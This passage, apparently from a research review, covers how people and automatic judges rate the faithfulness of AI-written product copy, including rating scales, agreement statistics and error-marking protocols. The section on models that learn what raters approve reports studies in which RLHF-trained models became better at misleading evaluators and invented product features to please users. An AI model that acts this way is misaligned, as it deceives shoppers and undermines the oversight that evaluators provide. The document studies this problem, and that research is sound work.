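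Human-written text is a better upper bound when its writers stick to the source. *ToTTo* (2020), a dataset of tables paired with single sentences, has several human references for the same table. It treated one reference as model output and compared it with the table and the other references. That reference consistently scored high, and two leading models were significantly less faithful.

### Whether raters kept the two scores apart

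Faithfulness and informativeness rose and fell together in the ratings by Koto and colleagues. Bullet points have twelve pairs of average scores, one for each kind of text in each test set, and in eleven pairs the two scores differ by no more than 0.03. The correlation between the two sets of averages is 0.98, or 0.97 without the extreme result for the image-only model. For paragraphs, it is 0.95.

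The two fractions don't have to behave like this. The fuller backpack description is less faithful but more informative than the short one. The columns would look much the same if the raters had formed a general impression of how well each description matched the product and then set both sliders to fit it.

Faithfulness and informativeness scores may also improve together because a model that receives the attributes can state more of them and is less likely to invent details. The scores do differ in places. The image-only bullet points for unfamiliar products scored 0.13 and 0.27, and most of the other paragraphs scored noticeably higher for faithfulness than for informativeness.

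An evaluator can't tell from average scores whether raters judged faithfulness and informativeness separately, but could test this by adding a short description, like the one for the backpack, to the set. Raters who did would score it near 100 for faithfulness and around 50 for informativeness.

The two raters who scored the same texts agreed only moderately. For the slider scores, the researchers report the correlation between the two raters:

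| Aspect | Bullet points | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Attractiveness | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Faithfulness | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Informativeness | 0.34 | 0.45 |

One rater's scores account for about a quarter of the variation in the other's when their correlation is 0.5, and about an eighth when it is 0.34. On the yes-or-no question about persuasive words, the raters' agreement was 39% of the way from chance to perfect for bullet points and 32% for paragraphs.

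The raters agreed about as much on attractiveness, a matter of taste, as on faithfulness, which they could check against the evidence on the screen.

When automatic judges score several qualities at once, the other questions in the prompt can also affect each score. Liang and colleagues had language models score e-commerce texts on up to 37 abilities, one at a time, in related groups or all together. Scoring in related groups gave results closer to the one-at-a-time scores than scoring all together did. A long form may affect human raters in the same way.

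### How the scale changes the result

The same text can get very different "faithfulness" scores in different studies. Four rating designs from research on tables show this when applied to the two backpack descriptions.

In *ToTTo*, a sentence is faithful only if the table or one of the references supports every piece of information in it. *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios* (2023) has raters score each sentence 0 or 1 and averages the scores. *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (2022) uses a scale from 1 to 5. A text gets 5 if the table supports all of it, 4 if the table supports some of it and contradicts none of it, 3 if the table neither supports nor contradicts it, and 2 if some facts conflict with the table.

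*Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) includes coverage in its definition of faithfulness, so a faithful text adds nothing to the table and also conveys as much of it as possible. The raters listed the names, dates and similar items in each text, calculated precision and recall against the table, and combined them into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

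| Design | Short description | Fuller description |
|---|---|---|
| Share of supported claims | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Whole text must be supported | Pass | Fail |
| Share of supported sentences | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Five-point scale | 5 | 4 |
| F1 score | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The share of supported sentences depends on which sentences contain the additions. All three are in the second sentence of the fuller description, so the first sentence counts as supported. If a writer moved "waterproof" to the first sentence, the score would drop to zero even though the claims would be the same.

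The five-point scale scores contradictions lower than inventions. A description that gets seven facts right and the laptop size wrong would score 2, while one consisting entirely of plausible inventions would score 3. This ordering may suit an encyclopedia editor who wants to find errors quickly, but a page of invented features is probably the bigger problem for a seller.

F1 combines precision and recall, so a description with three invented details can outscore an accurate one if it conveys more of the source record. Wang and colleagues also report precision and recall separately. Twenty raters judged 100 biographies from each of five systems, and the best system reached 79.8% precision and 65.3% recall. The raters also scored fluency from 1 to 4, and the systems' scores ranged only from 2.86 to 3.03. But counting names and dates suits biographies better than product copy, where an invented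 detail is often an adjective such as "waterproof".

A combined score for several texts can be calculated by adding up their counts before dividing or by averaging their separate scores. *Few-Shot Table-to-Text Generation with Prefix-Controlled Generator* (2022) used the first method on raters' counts of supported and hallucinated facts in 100 sentences. Under this method, the two backpack descriptions together score 8/11, or 0.73, while the average of their separate scores is 0.81. Adding up first gives more weight to texts with more claims, so it is the better measure of how often a claim is wrong.

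Definitions of informativeness vary even more, because some don't tie it to the source. Koto and colleagues asked for completeness relative to the available attributes, so an invented pocket shouldn't raise the score. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025), which deals with conversation, defines an informative text as one that is rich in information and helps the user learn something new. A rater using that definition for the backpack could give credit for the waterproof fabric, the padded straps and the hidden pocket. The same study defines a faithful text strictly, as one containing nothing that contradicts the given knowledge or that a reader can't verify from it, so an invented detail could raise the informativeness score and lower the faithfulness score.

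### Choosing between texts

Raters often find it easier to choose the better of two texts than to give each one a number. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) used such choices to compare 16 models that wrote one-sentence biographies from tables. Workers saw a table and two sentences and picked the better summary. The researchers asked them to consider naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness, and to penalize a sentence for any information from outside the table, even if it was true or valuable.

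The researchers turned the choices into scores with Thurstone's method. It assumes that a rater's impression of each system's text varies around a typical value, then finds the typical values that best explain which system won each comparison. The best type of model scored 0.40, the human references 0.20 and a template −0.19. In this collection, 62% of the human references contained extra information, which the instructions told workers to penalise. The sellers in the study by Koto and colleagues also lost points for adding information.

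These scores only compare the systems with one another, so a score of 0.40 doesn't mean that 40% of the output was correct. Workers also judged three qualities in a single choice. A template that fills gaps with table values should add almost no unsupported information, yet it scored well below the references. Workers must have disliked its style or found content missing, but the scores don't show which.

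Best-worst ranking is a quicker way to compare more than two texts. A rater sees several, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, the evaluator knows that A beats B, C and D, and that B and C beat D. Two decisions therefore give five of the six possible comparisons. A system's score is the number of times raters chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. The score runs from −1 to 1. This method would have suited the Koto study, which had four descriptions per product.

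Ranking avoids the problem of one rater using the slider more generously than another. But it has a serious weakness for judging faithfulness, because one text always ranks first even if all four contain invented features. *SCOPE* (2025) addresses this by letting raters declare a tie, and requires one whenever both texts contain an unsupported or incorrect statement. A description with one invention therefore ties with one that has six.

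*Exploring the Relationship Between Diversity and Quality in Ad Text Generation* (2025) measures attractiveness and consistency differently. Five annotators assessed 1,000 generated advertisements. For attractiveness, they chose between the generated text and a human reference. For consistency, they judged whether each generated text preserved the meaning of the input, without comparing it with another advertisement. Comparison suits attractiveness because advertisements compete for attention, but it doesn't help annotators judge whether the landing page supports an advertised discount.

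An overall preference may also be a poor measure of faithfulness. Liang and colleagues asked people who work in retail to choose between model outputs, then calculated how much weight each group of abilities needed to reproduce those choices. For product content, the largest share (41%) went to whether the text met the user's need and gave useful information. Input fidelity got less, perhaps partly because both texts in a pair were often equally faithful, in which case fidelity couldn't decide the choice.

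### Ratings of current models

The results for BART are out of date, since far stronger models now write product copy. Recent marketing studies usually lack part of Koto and colleagues' design. Some use human raters but don't compare the copy with its source, and others replace the raters with a language model.

In *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), 1,168 Americans used seven-point scales to rate whether an advertisement's text was clear, relevant and engaging, whether its image was appealing, and whether they were likely to click on it. The quality index was the average of these three ratings. None of them measured accuracy, so an advertisement for a discount that the seller doesn't offer could get the highest score.

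*LLMAdBench* (2026) compares advertisements placed inside chatbot replies. Raters chose which version read more smoothly, which advertisement they would be more likely to click, and which version felt more trustworthy and less manipulative. The question about trust comes closest to measuring faithfulness, but raters answer it from their impression of the wording, so they can find an advertisement trustworthy even when it invents a feature.

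Automatic measures can differ even more from the qualities they are named after. In *Machine Generated Product Advertisements*, Ghosh (2024) measured persuasiveness by the share of words that appear on a list of persuasive words, and clarity by how short the words were. Ghosh did not measure faithfulness. The old model GPT-2 scored highest on clarity, although Ghosh describes the output of every model except ChatGPT-4 as incoherent.

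Two recent studies had people check generated text for more than style. In one, *Attribute-Aware Controlled Product Generation with LLMs for E-commerce* (2026), expert reviewers read 2,000 synthetic product listings and found natural language in 99.6% of them. The attributes were consistent in 94.2% of the listings where the system had changed a correct value, but in only 88.3% of those where it was supposed to remove an attribute from the text. The study traces most of the errors to vague or mismatched attributes in the original data, so the errors may not mean that the system tends to invent details. Even so, the reviewers could not have used fluency to identify the listings with errors.

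*LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger check at Amazon. Reviewers accepted or rejected 150,000 short advertisements written by Claude Haiku and gave a reason for each rejection. They accepted 97.21%. "Over claim" was the reason for 13.92% of the rejections, or about 0.4% of all the advertisements.

That rate is probably too low. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of the verdicts and found that 3% of the acceptances were mistakes. If the same share holds for all the accepted advertisements, reviewers wrongly accepted about 4,400, slightly more than they rejected in total. The researchers don't say how many of the wrongly accepted advertisements contained an overclaim. Reviewers also gave only one reason per rejection, so an overclaim in an advertisement rejected as irrelevant wasn't counted.

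The studies with the clearest separation between scales rely on automatic judges. Wei and colleagues, who built Baidu's advertisement writer, had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 give each text a pass or fail on several qualities:

| Generator | Basic quality | Informativeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted with rules and examples | 98.5% | 52.1% | 56.4% |
| Baidu's *Interactor* | 98.6% | 71.5% | 87.2% |

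Basic quality, which covers wrong characters, punctuation and repetition, barely differs between the two systems, while faithfulness differs by 31 percentage points. The comparison favours *Interactor* because Wei and colleagues trained it with the same rules that the judge applied. Informativeness here means including relevant general knowledge, so it doesn't measure how much of the landing page the text conveys.

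*LandingAgent* (2026) has Claude Sonnet 4.6 score generated landing pages from 1 to 5. A faithful page accurately reflects the product description, the value proposition, the intended audience and the action the seller wants visitors to take. The definition doesn't mention added claims, so a page that met all four conditions but invented a free trial might still get a 5. *eC-Tab2Text* (2025), which generates text from product tables, gives its automatic judge separate instructions for fluency, faithfulness and correctness.

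Liang and colleagues found that 2026 models can still score higher on style than on faithfulness, or the reverse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 9.32 out of 10 for style and language but 8.72 for input fidelity, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 8.69 for style and 9.62 for fidelity. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3.5-397B improved its fidelity but lowered its style score by 0.48. Fidelity in this test includes covering every item the task requires as well as avoiding unsupported claims. Fluency itself averaged 9.45 across the 15 model configurations, while the usefulness and specificity of the content averaged 8.08 and stayed below 9 for every configuration.

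## Why raters miss unsupported claims and disagree about them

To judge whether a product description is faithful, a rater reads the source and the description, looks for support for each claim, decides whether the support is good enough, and turns the decision into a label or a score. Mistakes can happen at every step. One rater might skim the backpack record, assume it mentions water resistance, and accept "waterproof". Another might notice the record doesn't mention water but accept the word anyway, because many nylon bags keep rain out. Both give the same label, but the first rater was careless and the second applied a looser rule.

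Few researchers have studied these mistakes in marketing copy. Most of the experiments use chatbot answers, news summaries or questions about long passages, so their error rates may not apply to product descriptions.

### Reading the text and finding the evidence

Raters can overlook most of the errors in a long text. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied chatbot answers to medical questions. Medical professionals, students training for medical jobs and AI researchers first marked which sections of each answer contained an error, and GPT-5 then searched the same sections. Medical experts and fact-checkers reviewed 834 sections, mostly those where the raters disagreed or only GPT-5 had reported an error. An individual rater had found only 21% of the errors when the medical experts settled the disputed sections, and 20% when the fact-checkers did.

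The raters may have done somewhat better than this. The reviewers read comments from the raters and GPT-5 before their final decision, and a persuasive but mistaken comment could have swayed them. Some reviewers also counted missing information and bad references as errors, although the first raters' instructions didn't include these. But the medical experts reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgements, before they read any comments.

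These raters had to find their own evidence, whereas a rater of marketing copy has the source on the screen, though searching it can still be slow. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) had two graduate students check summaries of news and other documents, and found that locating the relevant passages took the most time. Unsupported claims take the longest to check because a rater can stop searching after finding support, but has to read the whole source to be sure there is none. Reading the whole source is quick for a six-line product record, but with a long landing page a hurried rater may assume that the support is somewhere further down.

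Raters can agree perfectly when the claims are numbers and the evidence is shown beside the claims. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a test of AI shopping assistants, two annotators checked the assistants' replies against prices and totals that a simulator had recalculated. They agreed on all 114 faithfulness verdicts. A claim that a bag is comfortable or easy to clean would be much harder to check against a record.

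### Confident wording

Persuasive copy is usually confident, and raters notice fewer errors in confident text. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models summarise news articles, answer how-to questions and write Amazon product descriptions. They instructed the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" knowledgeable. Crowdworkers who had not seen these instructions marked the errors in each text. The researchers also checked 300 texts, about 60 for each writing style.

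| Hidden instruction | Misstates the request (crowdworkers) | Misstates the request (researchers) | False statement (crowdworkers) | False statement (researchers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The first two columns come closest to measuring faithfulness, because they count texts that misrepresent or change information in the request, such as a product's specification. Crowdworkers reported fewer of these errors as the tone became more confident, although the researchers found no fewer. The share of texts in which the researchers found errors rose from 14.6% to 19.3%, but that is a difference of only a few texts, so the experiment doesn't show that confident texts contain more errors. Complicated language had no comparable effect on the crowdworkers.

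This experiment includes marketing text, but Hosking and colleagues combine the results for all three kinds of text, so the effect could be larger or smaller for product descriptions alone. The researchers also knew what they were testing when they made their own checks, which could have influenced their counts.

The crowdworkers' figures may be low partly because the researchers combined several workers' labels by majority vote. Suppose each of three raters has a 30% chance of noticing "waterproof". The chance that at least two notice it is 22%, so a majority vote would do worse than a single rater. The chance that at least one notices it is 66%. An evaluator who wants to find rare errors should therefore collect every claim that any rater flags, then have someone review the list to remove false alarms.

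Raters also let their general impression of a text affect their specific answers. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a text that a model had written for a different request. Workers correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also marked them as false and self-contradictory more often than texts that matched the request. Pairing a text with the wrong request doesn't change whether its claims are true. Raters may also mark fewer errors in a product description when they find it appealing, though this experiment didn't test that.

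Other surface features can create a good impression. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated answers from several language models relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, raters check a property listing's claims against the property's attributes, then rate how trustworthy the description feels, which gives them a separate place to record such impressions. The paper doesn't test whether adding the trust rating makes the claim checks more accurate.

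### Models that learn what raters approve

If raters miss confidently worded errors, a model trained on their approval can learn to make its errors more convincing. Such training usually uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's ratings or choices.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a small version of Llama 2. The model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of careful reading had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. The study used two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on people's choices between chatbot replies.

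| Training feedback | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Wrong decisions overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Choices between chatbot replies | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |

People approved of the model's answers more often, but the answers barely became more accurate. With the first kind of feedback, readers' decisions were worse than chance. The model already invented evidence before this training, but afterwards its inventions were more believable and its arguments more consistent. A version trained on whether answers were correct misled people much less, which suggests that the flawed feedback caused the problem.

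Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so the time limit forced readers to rely partly on the model's argument. A rater with the backpack record could check every attribute in that time, and might not be fooled. Someone checking an advertisement against a long landing page is more like the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment, although none of the texts in it were marketing copy.

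A later experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to selling. It tested shopping assistants in 1,200 simulated situations where the shopper could see only the prices of three products, while the assistant also had a list of features. When the list didn't specify whether the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, Llama 3 8B claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases. After the model was trained to please users, the rate was 84.5%. In one example, the trained assistant told the shopper that a microwave had a quick-start button, although the microwave's record didn't specify one. False claims about features that the list ruled out also increased, from 11.8% to 67.9%.

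The simulated shoppers couldn't see the features, so this experiment shows the effect of rewarding satisfaction when nobody checks the record. Raters who had the record might have penalised the invented button, and current models may behave differently from this small one.

Liang, Hu and colleagues also asked 1,200 people to judge assistants' replies, many of which recommended products or services. Ten people judged each reply for each kind of misleading language, including confident claims without evidence. They saw the user's question and the reply but no product record, so they had to guess which claims lacked evidence. Their agreement on whether replies contained such claims was only 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

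When the researchers showed another 300 people an AI judge's verdict and reasoning, 89% agreed with the judge about these claims. The researchers acknowledge that seeing the verdict first probably influenced people, so the agreement shows that people found the explanation acceptable, not that they would have reached the same verdict themselves.

### Turning a decision into a score

A rater who notices an unsupported claim can still give the text a high score because the rest is accurate. Cecil and Freedman asked their first raters to score overall accuracy from 1 to 3 and to label the sections. The correlation between the overall score and the share of sections with errors was only −0.39. Most answers with three or more sections and the highest possible average score contained at least one section with an error. The backpack description could likewise get a high overall score despite the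 unsupported word "waterproof".

Scores can also bunch together at the top of the scale. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three annotators rated the faithfulness of 100 answers from a search-based question-answering system on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.78, and alpha was 0.01. The paper attributes the low alpha to the lack of variation in the scores rather than to real disagreement. That is plausible, but the low alpha also means that one annotator's score gave little indication of which answers were less faithful. The average of the three scores was more useful and correlated at 0.59 with an automatic judge's scores.

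### Careless mistakes and reasonable disagreements

Raters can also disagree about whether general knowledge counts as support, and more careful reading won't settle this. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won a green jacket six times, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A rater who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket will probably accept the summary, but one who doesn't may reject it.

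Ding and colleagues therefore created a separate label for sentences that follow from the document only with outside knowledge, and they required annotators to cite a reliable web page for that knowledge. The claim that the 680-gram backpack weighs less than a litre of milk would get this label, because the record doesn't give the weight of milk. The label wouldn't apply to "waterproof", because general knowledge about nylon doesn't establish that this bag is waterproof.

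The annotators gave this label to 9% of 2,044 summary sentences. They labelled about 15% as contradicted or fabricated, and fewer than 1% as ambiguous for other reasons. For GPT-5, 6% of sentences were contradicted or fabricated, and another 16% either depended on outside knowledge or were ambiguous. A strict evaluator could therefore report an error rate of up to 22% where a lenient one would report 6%.

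Borderline cases also lower agreement. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries with human labels, separates unwanted additions from questionable ones, which people may classify differently. It also has a label for benign additions, which are supported by common sense or general knowledge. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.748 for texts that were clearly consistent or clearly unwanted. It fell to 0.58 when "questionable" labels were counted as a separate category.

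Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) designed *VariErr NLI* to tell carelessness from real disagreement. Four annotators read 500 pairs of short texts, decided whether the second text followed from the first, conflicted with it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons without names and judged whether each reason made sense. A label counted as a mistake if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason.

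In one pair, the first text says that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator decided that the second followed from the first, then rejected that reasoning on seeing it again. Overall, the annotators withdrew 221 of their 1,933 reasons, and alpha for the remaining labels rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Alpha rose to 0.69 when the only labels kept were those whose reasons most of the other annotators accepted.

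Part of this improvement is automatic, since removing labels that colleagues reject raises agreement. Some annotators may also have changed their minds because someone else's reason persuaded them. But even after the strictest selection, the pairs still averaged 1.28 different labels each, so some of the disagreement was probably reasonable. Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so ordinary marketing copy may produce less disagreement.

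The same method would suit product descriptions. If raters have to name the attribute that supports each claim, a rater who accepts "waterproof" and names the nylon has applied a looser rule, which the evaluator can then allow or forbid. A rater who accepts the claim but can't name any attribute probably made a mistake.

### How kappa can be low when raters usually agree

Evaluators often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two raters will sometimes agree by chance:

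κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept using the labels at the same rate. Suppose that two raters label 100 product descriptions:

| | Rater B: supported | Rater B: unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: supported | 93 | 3 | 96 |
| Rater A: unsupported claim | 3 | 1 | 4 |
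| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

The raters agree on 94 descriptions, so pₒ is 0.94. Each rater calls 96% of the descriptions supported, so they would both do so by chance for 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, of them. They would both report an unsupported claim for another 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.9232, and

κ = (0.94 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) = 0.22

The result depends heavily on how common unsupported claims are. Here are three sets of labels in which each rater flags three descriptions that the other accepts:

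| Both accept | Both flag | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 47 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 93 | 1 | 94% | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| 94 | 0 | 94% | −0.03 | 0.94 |

Real studies show the same effect. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), two annotators agreed on 94.1% of 102 answers to general-knowledge questions, and kappa was 0.83. If both annotators used each label at the same rate, the less common label must have made up about 23% of the answers. In one experiment in *ragR* (2026), two annotators disagreed on only one of 30 statements, but kappa was 0 because one of them had accepted every statement.

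Medical statisticians, who see the same effect when doctors diagnose a rare disease, call this the kappa paradox. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* discuss AC1 as an alternative that depends less on how common each label is. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of texts that the two raters flag. This estimate shrinks as flags become rarer, while kappa's grows.

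AC1 can give too favourable an impression when the aim is to find unsupported claims. In the worked example, the two raters flagged seven descriptions between them, but both flagged only one of them. The AC1 of 0.94 mostly reflects the 93 that both accepted. In the medical study, pairs of raters agreed about 85% of the time, but alpha, which penalises rare labels much as kappa does, was only 0.15. Cecil and Freedman attribute this gap partly to how rare the errors were, but each rater also missed about four fifths of them.

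Kappa is also unstable when there are few flags. In the worked example, kappa would have risen from 0.22 to 0.42 if rater B had flagged one more of the descriptions that rater A flagged. An evaluator can avoid much of the confusion by publishing the four counts, which show how often the raters agreed on a problem.

### What published evaluations report

Many evaluators don't publish enough to show whether their raters were reliable. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Nearly half evaluated summaries, and nine evaluated text written from data, the category closest to product descriptions written from a record.

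The most common method, used in 28 evaluations, was to sort texts into categories such as "hallucinated" and "not hallucinated". Another 14 used rating scales with a few points, 12 had raters mark the faulty words, and five compared pairs of texts. One used a continuous scale, two used other methods, and two didn't specify one.

Most evaluators defined hallucination as a departure from the source, but seven papers compared the text with outside knowledge, and 11 left it unclear what raters should compare it with. Five gave no definition. One definition assigned the same score to gibberish and to a text with even one error ("even if there is one stuff that is not correct"), so raters had to guess whether "correct" meant supported by the source or true.

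Researchers gave no agreement figure for 27 of the 64 evaluations. Among the rest, Schmidtová and colleagues classed agreement as high in 20, medium in 15 and low in 2. They suspect that researchers tend to leave out low figures because reviewers might reject the paper. The published figures probably make raters look more consistent than they are.

Only 22 evaluations described any quality assurance, such as a trial round or rater training, and only six gave raters examples. Eight reported all ten details on the survey's list of essentials, including who the raters were, what instructions they received and how much they earned. Some of the other evaluators may have trained their raters well without mentioning it.

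### What improves the ratings

Researchers widely recommend training and worked examples, but there is little direct evidence of how much they help. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), annotators had a 45-minute training session and a guide with examples of each type of error. Kappa was between 0.72 and 0.81 in the three languages tested, but there was no untrained group for comparison. The annotators also saw each altered sentence next to the original, so they only had to classify a visible change, which is easier than searching a landing page for support for a claim when there is none.

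Ding and colleagues had annotators study examples and pass a quiz on difficult cases. The software then rejected any label that conflicted with the annotator's answers to simpler questions, such as whether the document supported the sentence. A second annotator reviewed every label. These safeguards should catch both misunderstood rules and careless mistakes, but the researchers don't report how much each one contributed.

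Evaluators can plant errors in the texts to check whether raters find the kind of problem that matters, but obvious errors are a poor test. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers scored a text written for a different request lower than the text it was paired with more than 97% of the time, yet they reported far fewer inconsistencies than the researchers did. A better test for product copy would be to add one plausible feature, such as a hidden pocket, to an otherwise faithful description.

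Researchers can also use planted errors to correct roughly for the claims raters miss. If raters find 28 of 40 planted claims, they detect about 70%. If they report unsupported claims in 5% of the other descriptions, the true rate is probably nearer 7%. This assumes planted claims are as hard to find as real ones and that raters raise few false alarms. With only 40 planted claims, the detection rate could easily be anywhere from about 56% to 84%.

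A pilot round lets evaluators settle unclear rules before the main evaluation. Pilots were the most common form of quality assurance in the survey by Schmidtová and colleagues, but only seven evaluations mentioned one. The survey recommends testing any new definition on raters first, though it doesn't measure the effect. A pilot can also show how many texts the evaluation needs. If raters flag 4% of descriptions in the pilot, the evaluator will need about 1,250 descriptions to collect 50 flagged ones.

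Domain experts seem more useful for deciding disputed cases than for finding errors on a first reading. Cecil and Freedman found that medical professionals, students and AI researchers all missed most of the errors in the first round. When two medical experts reviewed the same disputed section, they still disagreed 19% of the time. In marketing, expertise can also lead raters to miss unsupported claims. A backpack specialist who knows that the bag is waterproof may accept the claim without noticing that the record omits it.

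There is better evidence for a second pass in which people check suggested errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports that earlier human annotators had often left out errors in summaries. The researchers had a language model suggest as many possible errors as it could, then decided for themselves which were real. Two of them checked the same 150 examples and agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. Cecil and Freedman also tried this on an existing set of medical answers, where experts confirmed 78% of the errors that GPT-5 had suggested and the original annotators had not marked.

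Reviewers may simply accept such suggestions, as the study with the AI judge's explanations suggests. An evaluator could measure this by mixing claims that the source clearly supports into the list of suspected errors and counting how many the reviewers wrongly confirm as errors.

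## Checking copy claim by claim

A score of 70 out of 100 for faithfulness doesn't show a seller which claims to fix. Evaluators who need that detail can ask raters to mark the wrong words, label every claim as supported or unsupported, or check each product attribute the text mentions.

These designs can give different results for the same sentence. Suppose a generator writes "This navy nylon backpack has waterproof fabric and a sleeve for a 15-inch laptop" from the record used above. A rater who marks words would highlight "waterproof" as unsupported and "15-inch" as contradicted. A rater who labels claims would find that the record supports two of the four (navy and nylon). A rater who checks attributes would find two of the three correct (colour and material, but not laptop sleeve) and wouldn't check whether the fabric is waterproof, because the record has no attribute for it.

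### Marking the words that are wrong

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, describe a detailed protocol for marking errors. They tested it on 21 basketball reports that three neural systems had written from game statistics. The protocol has four steps:

1. Candidates mark the errors in a text that the researchers have already annotated, and only those who find at least 70% of the known errors continue. Eighteen people tried this on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Ten made no effort, four failed and four passed, one of whom declined further work.
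2. Three annotators read each text. They mark every error, suggest a correction and choose one of six categories: wrong number, wrong name, wrong word, misleading context, not checkable, or other.
3. If there are several ways to correct a sentence, annotators choose the one with the fewest corrections. When a report credits one player with another's points and rebounds, they mark the name once instead of marking both numbers.
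4. The researchers merge the three sets of marks. They ignore small differences in how many words people highlighted, fix marks that break the instructions, and otherwise follow the majority.

Each annotator earned $8 per report, so each report cost about $29 with three annotators and Amazon's 20% fee. The researchers also spent about 30 minutes on each report. The reports averaged 289 words and contained 418 errors in total, or about 20 each.

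Agreement on the type of error was high, with a kappa of 0.79, but Thomson and Reiter calculated this figure after fixing the marks that broke the instructions, so the original marks agreed less well. All three annotators gave the same label to 71% of the name errors and 67% of the number errors, but to only 36% of the word errors. In most disagreements, one annotator had not marked the error. Additions to product copy are often single words such as "waterproof", so the figure for word errors may be the best guide to how well annotators would agree on such additions.

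The protocol measures factuality rather than faithfulness. If a report names a team's next opponent but the source statistics don't include future games, annotators mark an error only if the opponent is wrong. Thomson and Reiter argue that readers care about truth, and that people who know basketball can check facts more easily than they can check a system's input. Raters of product copy usually have only the product record, so their instructions would have to tell them to mark any claim it doesn't support.

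*Generation Challenges* (2021) reports on a competition to find such errors, for which the organisers annotated 90 basketball texts with this protocol. At the earlier rates, that would cost about $2,600 and take about 45 hours of the researchers' time. Better software can reduce the work of merging. The tool in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) automatically fits each mark to whole words, and annotators also record how severe each error is. Severity labels would let a seller deal with a serious error, such as an invented warranty, before a minor one, such as an invented pocket.

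In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used a cheaper version on texts closer to product copy. They had language models write short summaries of data about phones, weather and football matches. Their categories include "contradictory" and "not checkable", which correspond to contradicted and unsupported claims. A third category, "misleading", covers statements that are technically true but leave out something important, and would fit the advertisement that gave only the lowest price in a range.

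Fifty of the 230 people who took the qualifying test passed. The annotation cost about 50 cents per text, less than Thomson and Reiter paid, partly because the texts were shorter and most had only one annotator. Thomson and Reiter still paid roughly eight times as much per word and per annotator.

Kasner and colleagues reviewed 108 of the cheaper marks and judged 45% fully correct, 19% partly correct or in the wrong category, and 29% incorrect. The task is hard for experts too. When seven of the researchers marked the same 12 texts, their marks overlapped by only 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect overlap.

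Annotators also can't highlight something that isn't there, so a missing warranty needs a separate check for informativeness.

### The "according to" test

Raters can also give a strict verdict on the whole text. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a text "attributable to identified sources" if the rater answers yes to two questions. The rater first reads the text without the source and decides whether its meaning is clear. If it is, the rater sees the source and decides whether everything in the text is still accurate with "according to the source" put in front of it.

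"According to the record, the backpack holds 22 litres" passes this test, and "According to the record, the backpack is waterproof" fails. The wording helps a rater who knows that many nylon bags keep rain out, because the question is about the record rather than the bag. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source at first made raters judge unclear wording more strictly, since they couldn't use the source to work out what it meant.

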